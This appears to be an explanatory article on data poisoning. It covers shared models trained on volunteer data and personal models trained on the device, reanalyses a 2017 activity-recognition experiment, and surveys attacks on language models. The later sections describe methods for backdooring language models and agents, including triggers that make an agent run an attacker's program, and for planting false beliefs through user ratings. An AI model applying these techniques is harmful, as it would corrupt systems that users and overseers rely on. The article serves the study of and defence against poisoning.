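# Data poisoning of shared models built from volunteer data and of personal models trained on the device

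## What are the shared and the personal model, and what does it mean to poison them?

Data poisoning is an attack that tampers with the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The model gets its behaviour from these examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour. Systems that take examples from strangers are an obvious target. Some of these systems train twice, first in the cloud on data from many volunteers, and then on each user's device on that user's data alone.

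Servia-Rodriguez, Wang and colleagues proposed such a system in *Personal Model Training under Privacy Constraints* (2017) to keep most personal data out of the cloud. The first round of training produces a shared model, which goes to every user. The second round, called personalisation, turns each user's copy into a personal model. They also briefly claim that malicious volunteers can corrupt the shared model with fake samples, but that corrupting a personal model requires access to the user's device. Both parts of this claim seem reasonable, and both depend on how the two models are trained.

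### Training twice

A phone can use its motion sensor to recognise whether its owner is walking, jogging or sitting. To train a model to do this, the developer recruits volunteers, who carry a phone in a pocket and report what they are doing. Software cuts the recordings into ten-second windows and summarises each window as a few dozen numbers, such as the average acceleration. Those numbers are the input, $x$, and the activity the volunteer reported is the label, $y$. An input and its label together make one training sample. A sample is corrupt if an attacker has chosen or altered its input or label.

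The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $w$. The small neural network in the 2017 proposal has 6,406 of them. The formula takes a window and produces a score for each activity, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. Training starts with random parameters and gradually improves them.

Each improvement is a gradient step. Suppose the model gives a window the probabilities 0.7 for walking, 0.2 for jogging and 0.1 for sitting, and the label is "walking". The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the output fits the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled activity, here $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The step moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

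$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(x, y; w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Three of the parameters each add a constant to one activity's score. With the label "walking", the step raises the walking constant by $0.3\eta$ and lowers the other two by $0.2\eta$ and $0.1\eta$. If the same window is labeled "sitting" instead, the loss jumps to $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, and the step lowers the walking constant by $0.7\eta$ and raises the sitting constant by $0.9\eta$. Nothing in the calculation checks whether the label is true. In this example the false label changes the constants more than the true one does, because the model already favored the true label.

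Training the shared model means repeating such steps to make the average loss small over all $n$ samples from the volunteers:

$$w_S = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w), \qquad \text{starting from random } w$$

A new user's phone then registers with the server and asks for the shared model. In the 2017 design the server can either approve the download or reply with a list of other users' devices that hold a copy. The phone starts recognising activities straight away. It also prompts its owner to "validate" the results by reporting the real activity, and each answer turns a window into a labelled sample. Once the phone has collected $m$ samples from its owner $u$, it retrains:

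$$w_P = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(x^{u}_j, y^{u}_j; w), \qquad \text{starting from } w = w_S$$

The volunteers' samples do not appear in the second formula and affect the personal model only through its starting point. The starting point matters because a neural network's loss has many low points and because the retraining in the proposal is cautious. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 on the device, against 0.05 in the cloud, and stopped training once accuracy on held-out samples no longer improved. ("Arg min" is therefore shorthand for training that heads toward a minimum and stops on the way.) If the loss had a single lowest point and the phone trained all the way down to it, the starting point would make no difference, and poison in the shared model would not affect the personal one. As it is, the personal model inherits a good deal from the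 shared one. The design is meant to work this way, since a local model trained from scratch on the owner's data alone needed more than 150 labelled samples to catch up, but it also means that corruption could pass from the shared model to the personal one.

Systems differ in how much of the model they retrain. The 2017 proposal allows every parameter to change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes a narrower kind of fine-tuning, in which the user downloads a model, freezes the part that turns raw input into features, and trains only the final classifier. Anything an attacker has put into the frozen part remains unchanged during this training.

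### Sending data and sending updates

In the 2017 proposal, "volunteer data" meant labelled recordings that volunteers handed over, and a cloud server trained the shared model on them. The developer could also use public data first and recruit volunteers only if there was too little of it.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for training in which the raw data never leave the device. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, known as clients. Each client takes gradient steps on its own data and returns only an update to the model. The server then combines the updates, usually by a weighted average, in a step called aggregation. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues distinguished their work from federated learning, which aimed to train one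 global model on many parties' private data. They wanted a separate model for each person, built on a modest amount of openly shared data.

A dishonest volunteer in the original sense has to poison the model through recordings and labels, which the developer can at least look at, while a dishonest client can submit thousands or millions of numbers that go more or less directly into the model.

The line between the two has recently blurred. Google long trained models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, on gradients that phones computed. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the replacement, now in production. Phones upload encrypted training data, which the server can decrypt only inside trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps a running program's memory secret and lets outsiders verify which program is running. For one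 Japanese-language model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition that depends on the clients' control over their data and no longer on where the computing happens. A dishonest phone can upload corrupt samples but has no obvious way to submit a made-up gradient, because the program on the server computes the gradients. However, the operator cannot read the uploads, so nobody can inspect them for oddities as the developer of the 2017 system could.

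### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It uses "poisoning" only for interference during training. Feeding a finished model a deceptive input is a separate attack, called evasion. Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants and what they tamper with.

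An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. In the phone example, the app starts confusing walking with sitting for everybody, until people stop using it. NIST classifies this as an attack on availability because the damage amounts to a denial of service.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. The attacker might want the app to record one person's slow, shuffling walk as sitting, while it stays accurate for everyone else.

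A backdoor ties the wrong output to a trigger, a feature that the attacker can add to an input. Suppose some of the volunteers' windows contain a quick double tap on the phone's case, all labeled "sitting". A model trained on them may learn that a double tap means sitting. If it does, the app records sitting when someone taps the phone twice while jogging, but works normally without the tap. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

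Papers differ in how they use the terms "targeted" and "backdoor". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, treats them as synonyms. It also covers backdoors whose trigger occurs naturally, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. For example, a model might classify every green car as a bird. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is not always clear either. An attack that ruins the app for all but a handful of users has an untargeted aim but much the same structure as a targeted attack.

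An attacker can corrupt samples or manipulate updates. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort corrupt samples by the part the attacker alters. Label flipping changes a window's label, for example from "jogging" to "sitting", but leaves its data intact. A clean-label attack perturbs the input and keeps the correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Most backdoors alter both, adding the trigger to the input and changing the label.

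In update poisoning, a client in federated learning skips its assigned training and sends whatever update its owner chooses. This is at least as powerful as corrupting samples, because any set of corrupt samples leads to some update, and a client that controls its own messages could send that update directly. It could also send countless updates that no real data would produce. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a defence able to stop manipulated updates from a fully informed attacker would therefore stop corrupt samples too. NIST calls update poisoning "model poisoning", a term that also covers a supplier tampering with a model before passing it on.

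### The attacker's position

To judge whether a system is vulnerable to poisoning, one must first specify the attacker in a threat model. Cinà and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It helps to split capability into access, meaning what the attacker can change, and budget, meaning how much of it they can change.

Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Anything in between is gray-box. In the two-stage pipeline, every user downloads the shared model, so an attacker can get it by becoming a user. Attackers who volunteer data for the first version have no released model to study, but those who volunteer data for the second can study the first. Outsiders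 know less about a personal model. They know the parameters it started from but not the samples it was then trained on, which puts them in a gray-box position.

Vassilev and colleagues list several kinds of attacker access, including control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. They separately list a restriction under which an attacker can influence samples but not their labels. A volunteer, who chooses both the movement and the label, is not restricted in this way. The restriction does apply to a stranger who jostles the owner's phone on a train, because the stranger affects the recording but the owner still answers the prompt for a label.

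The poisoning budget is usually the share of the training data that is corrupt. If 30 volunteers contribute 150 windows each, one dishonest volunteer controls 3.3% of the data. On a phone with 20 confirmed windows, a single wrong answer makes up 5%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the learning rate on the device is much smaller, but they show how little data a personal model is trained on.

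In federated learning, the attacker's budget also has a time dimension. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists how often the attacker takes part, whether several attackers can coordinate, and whether they can adapt as training goes on. An attacker who takes part in many rounds can watch the model change and adjust, whereas someone who supplies data to an ordinary training run typically does so once, before it begins. But if a server draws a few thousand devices at a time from hundreds of millions, a given phone may take part once or never, so sustained attacks require control of many devices.

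### Where an attacker can get in

Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues considered attacks through the volunteers and through the user's device, but there are other points between the first recording and the finished personal model where an attacker could tamper. Tampering before users download the shared model can affect all of them, while tampering afterwards affects one personal model at a time.

1. The volunteer. A contributor can report false activities, stage odd movements, or sign up under several names. Careless volunteers produce wrong labels too, and the gradient step treats an honest mistake exactly like a lie.

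2. The collection channel. Between the volunteer's phone and the training run lie an upload link, a storage server and perhaps a labelling service, and someone who breaks into any of these can alter samples from honest people. Public data open another door. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker of limited means could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

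3. The client update. This opening exists only where devices send updates. The client itself can manipulate the update, or someone can intercept and change it in transit. The server that does the aggregation belongs here as well, since an attacker who takes it over can write any model at all.

4. The download. An attacker who swaps the model on its way to the phone needs no corrupt samples. The 2017 design lets phones fetch the shared model from one another, which makes strangers into suppliers. Unless the phone checks a signature from the server, it has no means of telling an altered copy from a genuine one.

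5. The user's incoming data. A personal model learns from whatever arrives on the device. With a motion sensor, most of that comes from the owner's own body, and an outsider has little hold on it. Text is another matter. The second task in the 2017 proposal was sorting the documents on a user's computer by topic, and its examples of personal text include web pages and emails, which other people write. An attacker can send an email without ever gaining access to the device that will learn from it.

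6. The device itself. Malicious software, or a person with the unlocked phone in hand, can rewrite the stored windows, the owner's answers, the retraining code or the parameters. An attacker who can overwrite the parameters has no need to poison the data, because the personal model is just a file on the phone.

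## What did the 2017 experiment with poisoned volunteer data find?

In their one poisoning experiment, Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues altered the labels on up to 90% of the volunteers' samples, saw little harm, and concluded that the shared model was "quite robust". But their simulated attackers picked labels at random, which real attackers would have no reason to do, and random errors mostly cancel out. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against their own claim that malicious volunteers can corrupt the shared model.

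The experiment appears only in the second of the paper's three versions, from June 2017. The first version, from early 2017, has no poisoning test. The third, for the IoTDI conference in April 2018, omits the test but keeps the claim that corrupting a personal model requires access to the user's device. The slides of the conference talk, *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training* (Haddadi, 2018), present the same data and network without any poisoning test.

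### The data and the two rounds of training

The WISDM Lab at Fordham University collected the recordings under controlled laboratory conditions. Thirty-five people carried an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat and stood for set periods. The 2017 study used 5,418 ten-second windows, about 150 per person, and described each with 43 numbers. The lab told people what to do and when, so the labels were probably much more accurate than those of unsupervised volunteers.

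The network was small even for 2017. It had 43 inputs, 128 hidden units and six outputs, one per activity. Its 6,406 parameters consisted of 6,272 weights and 134 added constants.

Each participant took a turn as the new user. The shared model was trained on 80% of the other 34 participants' windows, and the remaining 20% were used to decide when to stop training. The personal model started from this shared model and was retrained on up to 60% of the new user's windows, with up to another 20% used to decide when to stop. The local model started from a random initialization and was trained on the same windows as the personal model. All three models were tested on the remaining 20% of the new user's windows.

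The two rounds differed in their learning rates and in how many windows each gradient step used. In the cloud, every step averaged the gradient over the whole training set. On the device, every step used a single window, since a real user's samples arrive one at a time. Both rounds allowed up to 1,000 passes through the data and applied the same small penalty on large weights. Averaging over the whole set greatly affected the poisoning result.

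### Accuracy without an attacker

When retrained on only a few of the new user's windows, the personal model was less accurate than the shared model it started from, even though those windows were unpoisoned and correctly labelled. It needed about 20 windows on average to become more accurate than the shared model. A drop in accuracy soon after retraining starts is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack.

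The local model needed far more data, overtaking the personal model after 163 windows on average. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues did not consider this significant, because only one participant had that many windows available for training. The average participant had about 90. For most people in the dataset, then, the shared model was a better starting point than a random one, even after training on all their data. Those who avoided it because they distrusted the volunteers would have had a less accurate model.

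### The two adversaries

The June 2017 version simulated two attackers, a "dumb" adversary and a "smarter" one. Each replaced the labels on between 10% and 90% of the shared training set and left the sensor readings unchanged. The dumb adversary chose each new label at random from the six activities, with equal probability. The smarter adversary chose labels in proportion to how often each activity occurs in the real data, so it used "walking" often and "standing" rarely.

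The smarter method hides the attack from anyone who only counts labels, because it keeps the total for each label roughly the same. Standing makes up 4.6% of the windows, but if the dumb adversary randomises 90% of the labels, "standing" rises to about 15% of all labels, which a developer could easily notice.

Neither adversary did much damage, which led to the conclusion that the model was "quite robust". The experiment measured corruption as a share of the pooled data, and even its lowest setting, 10%, was equivalent to corrupting all the data from three or four of the 34 volunteers.

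Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test an attack on the personal stage in any version, so they did not measure how easily an attacker can corrupt a personal model. The claim about device access is a reasonable argument, based on the system's design, about who can reach the stored data.

### Why evenly random labels did so little harm

The mild result follows from simple arithmetic. Let $c$ be the share of labels that the dumb adversary randomises. A window keeps its original label with probability $1-c$. Otherwise it gets one of six labels at random, and one time in six that happens to be the true one:

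$$P(\text{true label}) = 1 - c + \frac{c}{6}, \qquad P(\text{each false label}) = \frac{c}{6}$$

The true label is more likely than each false one by $1-c$, so it remains the most likely label unless the adversary randomises everything. At $c = 0.9$, a walking window has a 25% chance of being labelled "walking" and a 75% chance of getting a false label, split evenly among the other five labels at 15% each.

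The pushes from false labels therefore mostly offset each other in the gradient step. Averaged over many similar walking windows, the step moves each activity's constant in proportion to the gap between that activity's share of the labels and the probability the model gives it. The pushes balance once the model gives walking a probability of 0.25 and each other activity 0.15. The model is then much less confident, but walking still has the highest score, so the app still displays "walking". Accuracy depends only on the top answer and doesn't reflect the lost confidence.

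*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls label noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most likely label for every input unchanged. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise* that a learner that ignores this kind of noise can still approach the best possible classifier, given enough data. If the noise isn't class-preserving, more data of the same kind doesn't help without knowledge or assumptions about how the noise arose.

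The figure of 90% also overstates the attack, because a sixth of the random draws hit the true label, so only 75% of all the labels were false. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the tipping point for errors spread evenly among $k$ labels at a false share of $(k-1)/k$, which is 83% for six activities, and the dumb adversary never reached it. If the code had drawn only from the five false labels, randomising 90% would have left the true label at 10% and each false one at 18%, which is past the tipping point, and the result could have been a collapse rather than "quite robust".

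Other experiments from the same year fit this explanation. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still got 91% of the test digits right. Networks that averaged the gradient over more images at a time lost less accuracy to the noise, and when the researchers simulated averaging over an unlimited number, accuracy did not fall as the noise rose. The shared model in the poisoned-data experiment averaged the gradient over its entire training set, the largest number of examples available.

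However, the 34 volunteers supplied only roughly 4,200 training windows, so randomising 90% of the labels leaves about 420 untouched. In the digit experiments, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when ten random labels accompanied each correct one, and about 10,000 when fifty did. Under the error bound that Zhu and colleagues derived, a learner needs a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee if the true label's lead shrinks to a tenth of its size. So the arithmetic explains why the shared model could survive, but doesn't guarantee that it would with so few samples. It may have helped that recognising activities from 43 summary numbers is probably easier than reading digits from pixels, and that stopping early gave the network less time to memorise false labels.

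### When walking crowds out standing

The smarter adversary's labels are not spread evenly, so the lead of the true label depends on the activity. Write $p_t$ for the real share of the true activity and $p_j$ for that of some other activity. A window of the true activity keeps its label with probability $1 - c + c\,p_t$ and gets the other label with probability $c\,p_j$. The true label stays ahead as long as

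$$1 - c + c\,p_t > c\,p_j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{1}{1 + p_j - p_t}$$

Walking is the most common activity, at 38.4% of the windows in the WISDM Lab's published class counts, so its label is the first to overtake the others. (These counts cover 5,424 windows, six more than the 2017 study used.) The table applies the formula to the other five activities.

| True activity | Share of all windows | Share randomised when "walking" overtakes the true label | Chance of the true label at 90% randomised ("walking": 34.5%) |
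|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging | 30.0% | 92.2% | 37.0% |
| Upstairs | 11.7% | 78.9% | 20.5% |
| Downstairs | 9.8% | 77.7% | 18.8% |
| Sitting | 5.7% | 75.3% | 15.1% |
| Standing | 4.6% | 74.7% | 14.1% |

Up to about 75%, the smarter adversary should only lower the model's confidence, as the dumb one does. Between 75% and 79%, the model should start to mislabel the four rarer activities, one after another. At 80%, a model that always gave the most likely label would call every sitting, standing and stair-climbing window "walking".

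Such a model would be useless for most purposes but would still score 68%, because walking and jogging make up that much of the data. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm. A health app that has to notice when someone has been sitting all day could fail completely while its accuracy fell by less than a third. The smarter adversary would also do this with fewer false labels than the dumb one (66% against 75% at the highest setting), because it often draws the label "walking" for windows that really are walking.

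Even when 90% of the labels are randomised, they still carry some information, because a standing window has a 14% chance of being labelled "standing" and any other window has a 4% chance. A developer who knew how the adversary worked could correct for it, and Zhu and colleagues describe a family of methods for doing so when the noise depends only on the true label. The 2017 system used ordinary training, without this correction.

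### A conflicting result

In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) reported far worse damage on a very similar task. They used phone recordings of 30 volunteers doing six activities and replaced randomly chosen labels with random false ones. A small neural network scored 94% on clean data, 77% with 5% of the labels flipped, 39% with 15% and 19% with 30%. Random guessing among the six activities would score about 17%.

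These numbers are hard to explain by random flipping. With 30% of labels flipped at random, 70% of the windows in each class would keep their true label, and only 6% would get any particular false one. The researchers ran standard software with its default settings, so their network may have memorised more false labels than the 2017 network, but memorisation can't explain the gap either. A model that memorised every training label and gave each new window the label of the most similar training window would repeat a false label about 30% of the time and should still score around 66%. The random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and usually tolerates scattered errors well, fell to 27% in the same test.

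Something other than evenly scattered errors must have caused this result, perhaps flips that were less random than the description suggests, or a mistake in the code. Shahid and colleagues don't explain it. The 2017 result agrees with the theory and the digit experiments and deserves more weight, although it too comes from a single small dataset.

### Errors that agree with each other

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes noise, where chance decides which samples are open to tampering, from poisoning, where an attacker with a budget can choose which samples to tamper with. The two adversaries in the 2017 experiment had a budget but let chance pick both the samples and the new labels, so by this distinction they were closer to a faulty sensor or a careless volunteer than to an attacker. Rolnick and colleagues limited their conclusions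 to non-adversarial noise for the same reason.

An attacker can do much better by always using the same false label. Suppose two volunteers each submit 150 windows of themselves standing still and label all of them "sitting". The whole WISDM dataset has only 247 honest standing windows, so the 300 false labels would outnumber the true ones. The two volunteers would have supplied about 5% of the data, half of the smallest share that the 2017 experiment tried. This assumes that the attackers' standing data looks like everyone else's, which is roughly true when the phone is still in a pocket. Experiments with a few malicious contributors are needed to show whether such attacks work as well in practice, but the 2017 results provide no evidence against it.

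Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, built this distinction into their attacks on a radar system that recognises hand gestures. One attacker flips labels at random, another consistently relabels a gesture as one with a similar path, such as "push" as "pull", and a third consistently relabels it as one with a different path. They point out that a person can easily spot a picture of a cat labelled "dog", but would struggle to tell a radar image of a push from one of a pull. A row of 43 accelerometer statistics is no easier to check by eye.

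Theoretical results also differ for random and chosen errors. With two possible labels, a learner can tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%, given enough data. Following a classic proof by Kearns and Li, Diochnos shows that if an attacker can replace the input as well as the label, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the corrupt share of the data reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. To guarantee an error below 10%, the corrupt share must stay below 9.1%.

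The proof works much like the example of the two lying volunteers. Suppose a movement makes up 10% of normal use and the attacker controls 9.1% of the samples. Honest contributors supply the other 90.9%, and a tenth of those, also 9.1% of the total, show this movement with its true label. The attacker uses every corrupt sample to show the same movement with the opposite label. Both labels then appear equally often, so the learner can't determine which are honest, however many samples it collects. This is a worst case, and real data usually contain more clues. But the attacker in the proof only chooses what replaces the corrupted samples, not which samples are corrupted, and every volunteer in the 2017 design can do that.

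The experiment also left the sensor readings unchanged, so its results do not apply to samples that an attacker has optimised to do the most damage. It could not have revealed a backdoor either, because its test set contained no triggers.

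## How much damage can a few malicious contributors do to pooled training data?

The attackers simulated in 2017 spread false labels across every activity. An attacker who wants one particular mistake needs far fewer corrupt samples, because all of them can target that mistake. The number needed depends mainly on how many honest samples cover the same kind of input, and usually no honest samples contain a backdoor's trigger.

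### How a corrupt sample moves the model

In the earlier example of volunteers who label standing windows "sitting", 248 false labels are enough to outnumber the 247 honest ones, provided the windows all look alike. If the attacker instead drew each false label at random from the five wrong activities, "standing" would stay ahead until there were more than 1,235 added windows. Ordinary noise is also spread over windows from all six activities in their usual proportions, so it would take more than 27,000 added windows to get the same result.

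Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, planted four mislabelled copies of a photograph in a training set to make the model reveal whether the original was also in the set. The attack worked well when all four copies had the same false label, and it hardly mattered which label that was. With four different false labels, it did worse than an attack without poisoning, at least when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms.

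An attacker can also design the input so that each sample moves the parameters as far as possible. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive how far a small corrupt share $\varepsilon$ of the data shifts them:

$$w_\varepsilon - w_0 \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$$

Here $w_0$ stands for the parameters that honest data alone would produce, and $g$ is the average gradient of the corrupt samples at that point. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the honest loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave $w_0$ in each direction. The honest gradients sum to zero at $w_0$, so the corrupt gradients move the parameters until the honest loss is steep enough to balance them. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the attacker can shift the parameters further by making the corrupt gradients large and aligned, or by aiming them in a direction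 where the honest loss is nearly flat. Random labels do neither, since their gradients mostly cancel. The formula assumes a smooth loss with one well-defined minimum nearby, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

In 2008 Nelson, Joseph and colleagues used specially designed messages to make the SpamBayes spam filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. SpamBayes scores a message by its words, so a single training message labelled as spam and filled with everyday words can make thousands of them look suspicious. A second attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

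Finding the most harmful set of corrupt samples usually takes too much computation. Shahid and colleagues, whose puzzling results on activity recognition came up earlier, define an ideal attack that tries every set of windows and every way of relabelling them, training a new model each time. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to pick just 10 windows out of 1,000. Their practical version tries a few random sets and keeps the most harmful, but in the experiment they tried only one. Optimisation therefore can't explain the steep losses they reported, and we can learn little from the experiment about an attacker who chooses which labels to flip and how. Their motivating example is such an attacker, who trains a fall detector to record a fall caused by a heart attack as ordinary sitting.

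A clean-label attack is harder to design because it keeps the true label. Suppose a volunteer wants a double tap on the phone to mean "sitting", and submits windows recorded while really sitting and tapping. If the model already gives such a window a 98% probability of sitting, the gradient step raises the sitting constant by only $0.02\eta$. The rest of the window already predicts the label, so the model learns almost nothing about the tap. The attacker therefore makes the rest of the window misleading, perhaps by bouncing a leg until the recording looks like walking. If the model now gives sitting a 30% probability, the step is $0.7\eta$, or 35 times as large, and the tap is one of the few features that fit the label.

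Most backdoor attacks also change the label, which is simpler. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the standard method for images. The attacker picks some training images at random, puts a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes all their labels to the same class. The square is the only thing these images have in common, so it is the only feature that reliably predicts the new label. The experimenters then test the model on untouched images to see whether it still works, and on images with the square to see whether the backdoor works.

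In terms of the formula, a trigger gives the attacker a direction in which the honest loss is almost flat. If no honest volunteer ever taps the phone twice, a parameter that responds only to double taps can take nearly any value without changing the loss on honest data. The attacker therefore needs only enough corrupt samples for the model to learn the pattern, even if honest samples outnumber them.

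### Does the share or the number of corrupt samples matter?

General damage depends on the attacker's share of the training data, $\varepsilon$. In the formula, the parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$. They start at a minimum of the loss on honest data, where the loss is flat, so that loss should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, and an attacker with half the share should do a quarter of the damage. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage followed a power of $\varepsilon$, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Either way, adding honest data reduces this kind of damage.

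They dilute backdoors much less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training set, regardless of its size. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

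The attack counted as a success if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high for text that is hard to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A second set of experiments used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share. However, poisoned samples worked less well when they were packed tightly into the same gradient steps, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the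 behaviour.

The pattern held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished language model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, and in each case somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones brought the attack success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to these runs, with $n$ for the total number of samples and $k$ for the number poisoned:

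$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, when the data grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned samples, whatever success rate they want. The fit is rough, since the formula puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 samples, below the measured range, and the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned samples needed rose from 20 to 90.

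The figure of 250 documents applies to a crude behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that a short simulated alignment training largely removed the German backdoor.

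Later experiments support the fixed-number pattern but suggest that harder behaviours require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, meant to plant a hidden action in an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and it did so regularly only with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data didn't protect the model, and it helped to hide the attack by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

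Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a more ambitious attack. They tried to create an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever it encounters a file path containing a certain company's name. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, and then trained the models to act as agents using only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest, with 600 million. The attack still worked occasionally at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment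 can't show whether success depends on the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data. It does suggest that larger models are easier to poison in this way.

It isn't clear that these results carry over to a system like the one proposed in 2017, partly because of how that system averages gradients. When a model trains on small batches, each corrupt sample moves it by roughly the same amount on every pass through the data, however many honest samples there are, because more honest data add steps without shrinking the corrupt ones. The 2017 cloud training averaged the gradient over the whole pool, so each pass was a single step and each sample's influence was inversely proportional to the size of the pool. With the number of passes capped at 1,000, doubling the honest data would halve the total influence of each corrupt window. The corrupt share of the data should therefore matter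 more in that system, even for a backdoor. None of these experiments used a network nearly as small as 6,406 parameters, so any estimate of the number of windows needed for a double-tap backdoor is a guess.

Whether an attack needs a certain number of corrupt samples or a certain share of the data makes little practical difference for a pool as small as the WISDM data, where 250 windows are about 5% of the total. It matters much more for a system like Google's keyboard training, which receives millions of uploads. An attacker there could not control even 1% of them but could easily send a few hundred corrupt samples.

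### Poisoning through ratings

People also contribute training data when they rate a model's output. Each time a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", the spam filter gets a labelled sample. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their own spam as legitimate. This is a consistent label flip against a shared model with a very large number of users. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

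Bursztein also describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down the rankings in Apple's and Google's app stores. The campaign targeted a ranking, so it wasn't strictly data poisoning, but it shows that a crowd of real people can coordinate false feedback without breaking into any system.

Chatbot developers also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which let users rate the model's answers but not submit whole samples of their own. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. In its example, an attacker wants the model to treat an invented African animal called a wag as real. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags live in the jungle or that no such species exists. When the model gives the false answer,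 the attacker rates it highly.

The coin flip solves a problem with the gradient. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, the attacker gets to reward it in a fraction $p$ of the conversations, and each reward raises that answer's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The average push is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

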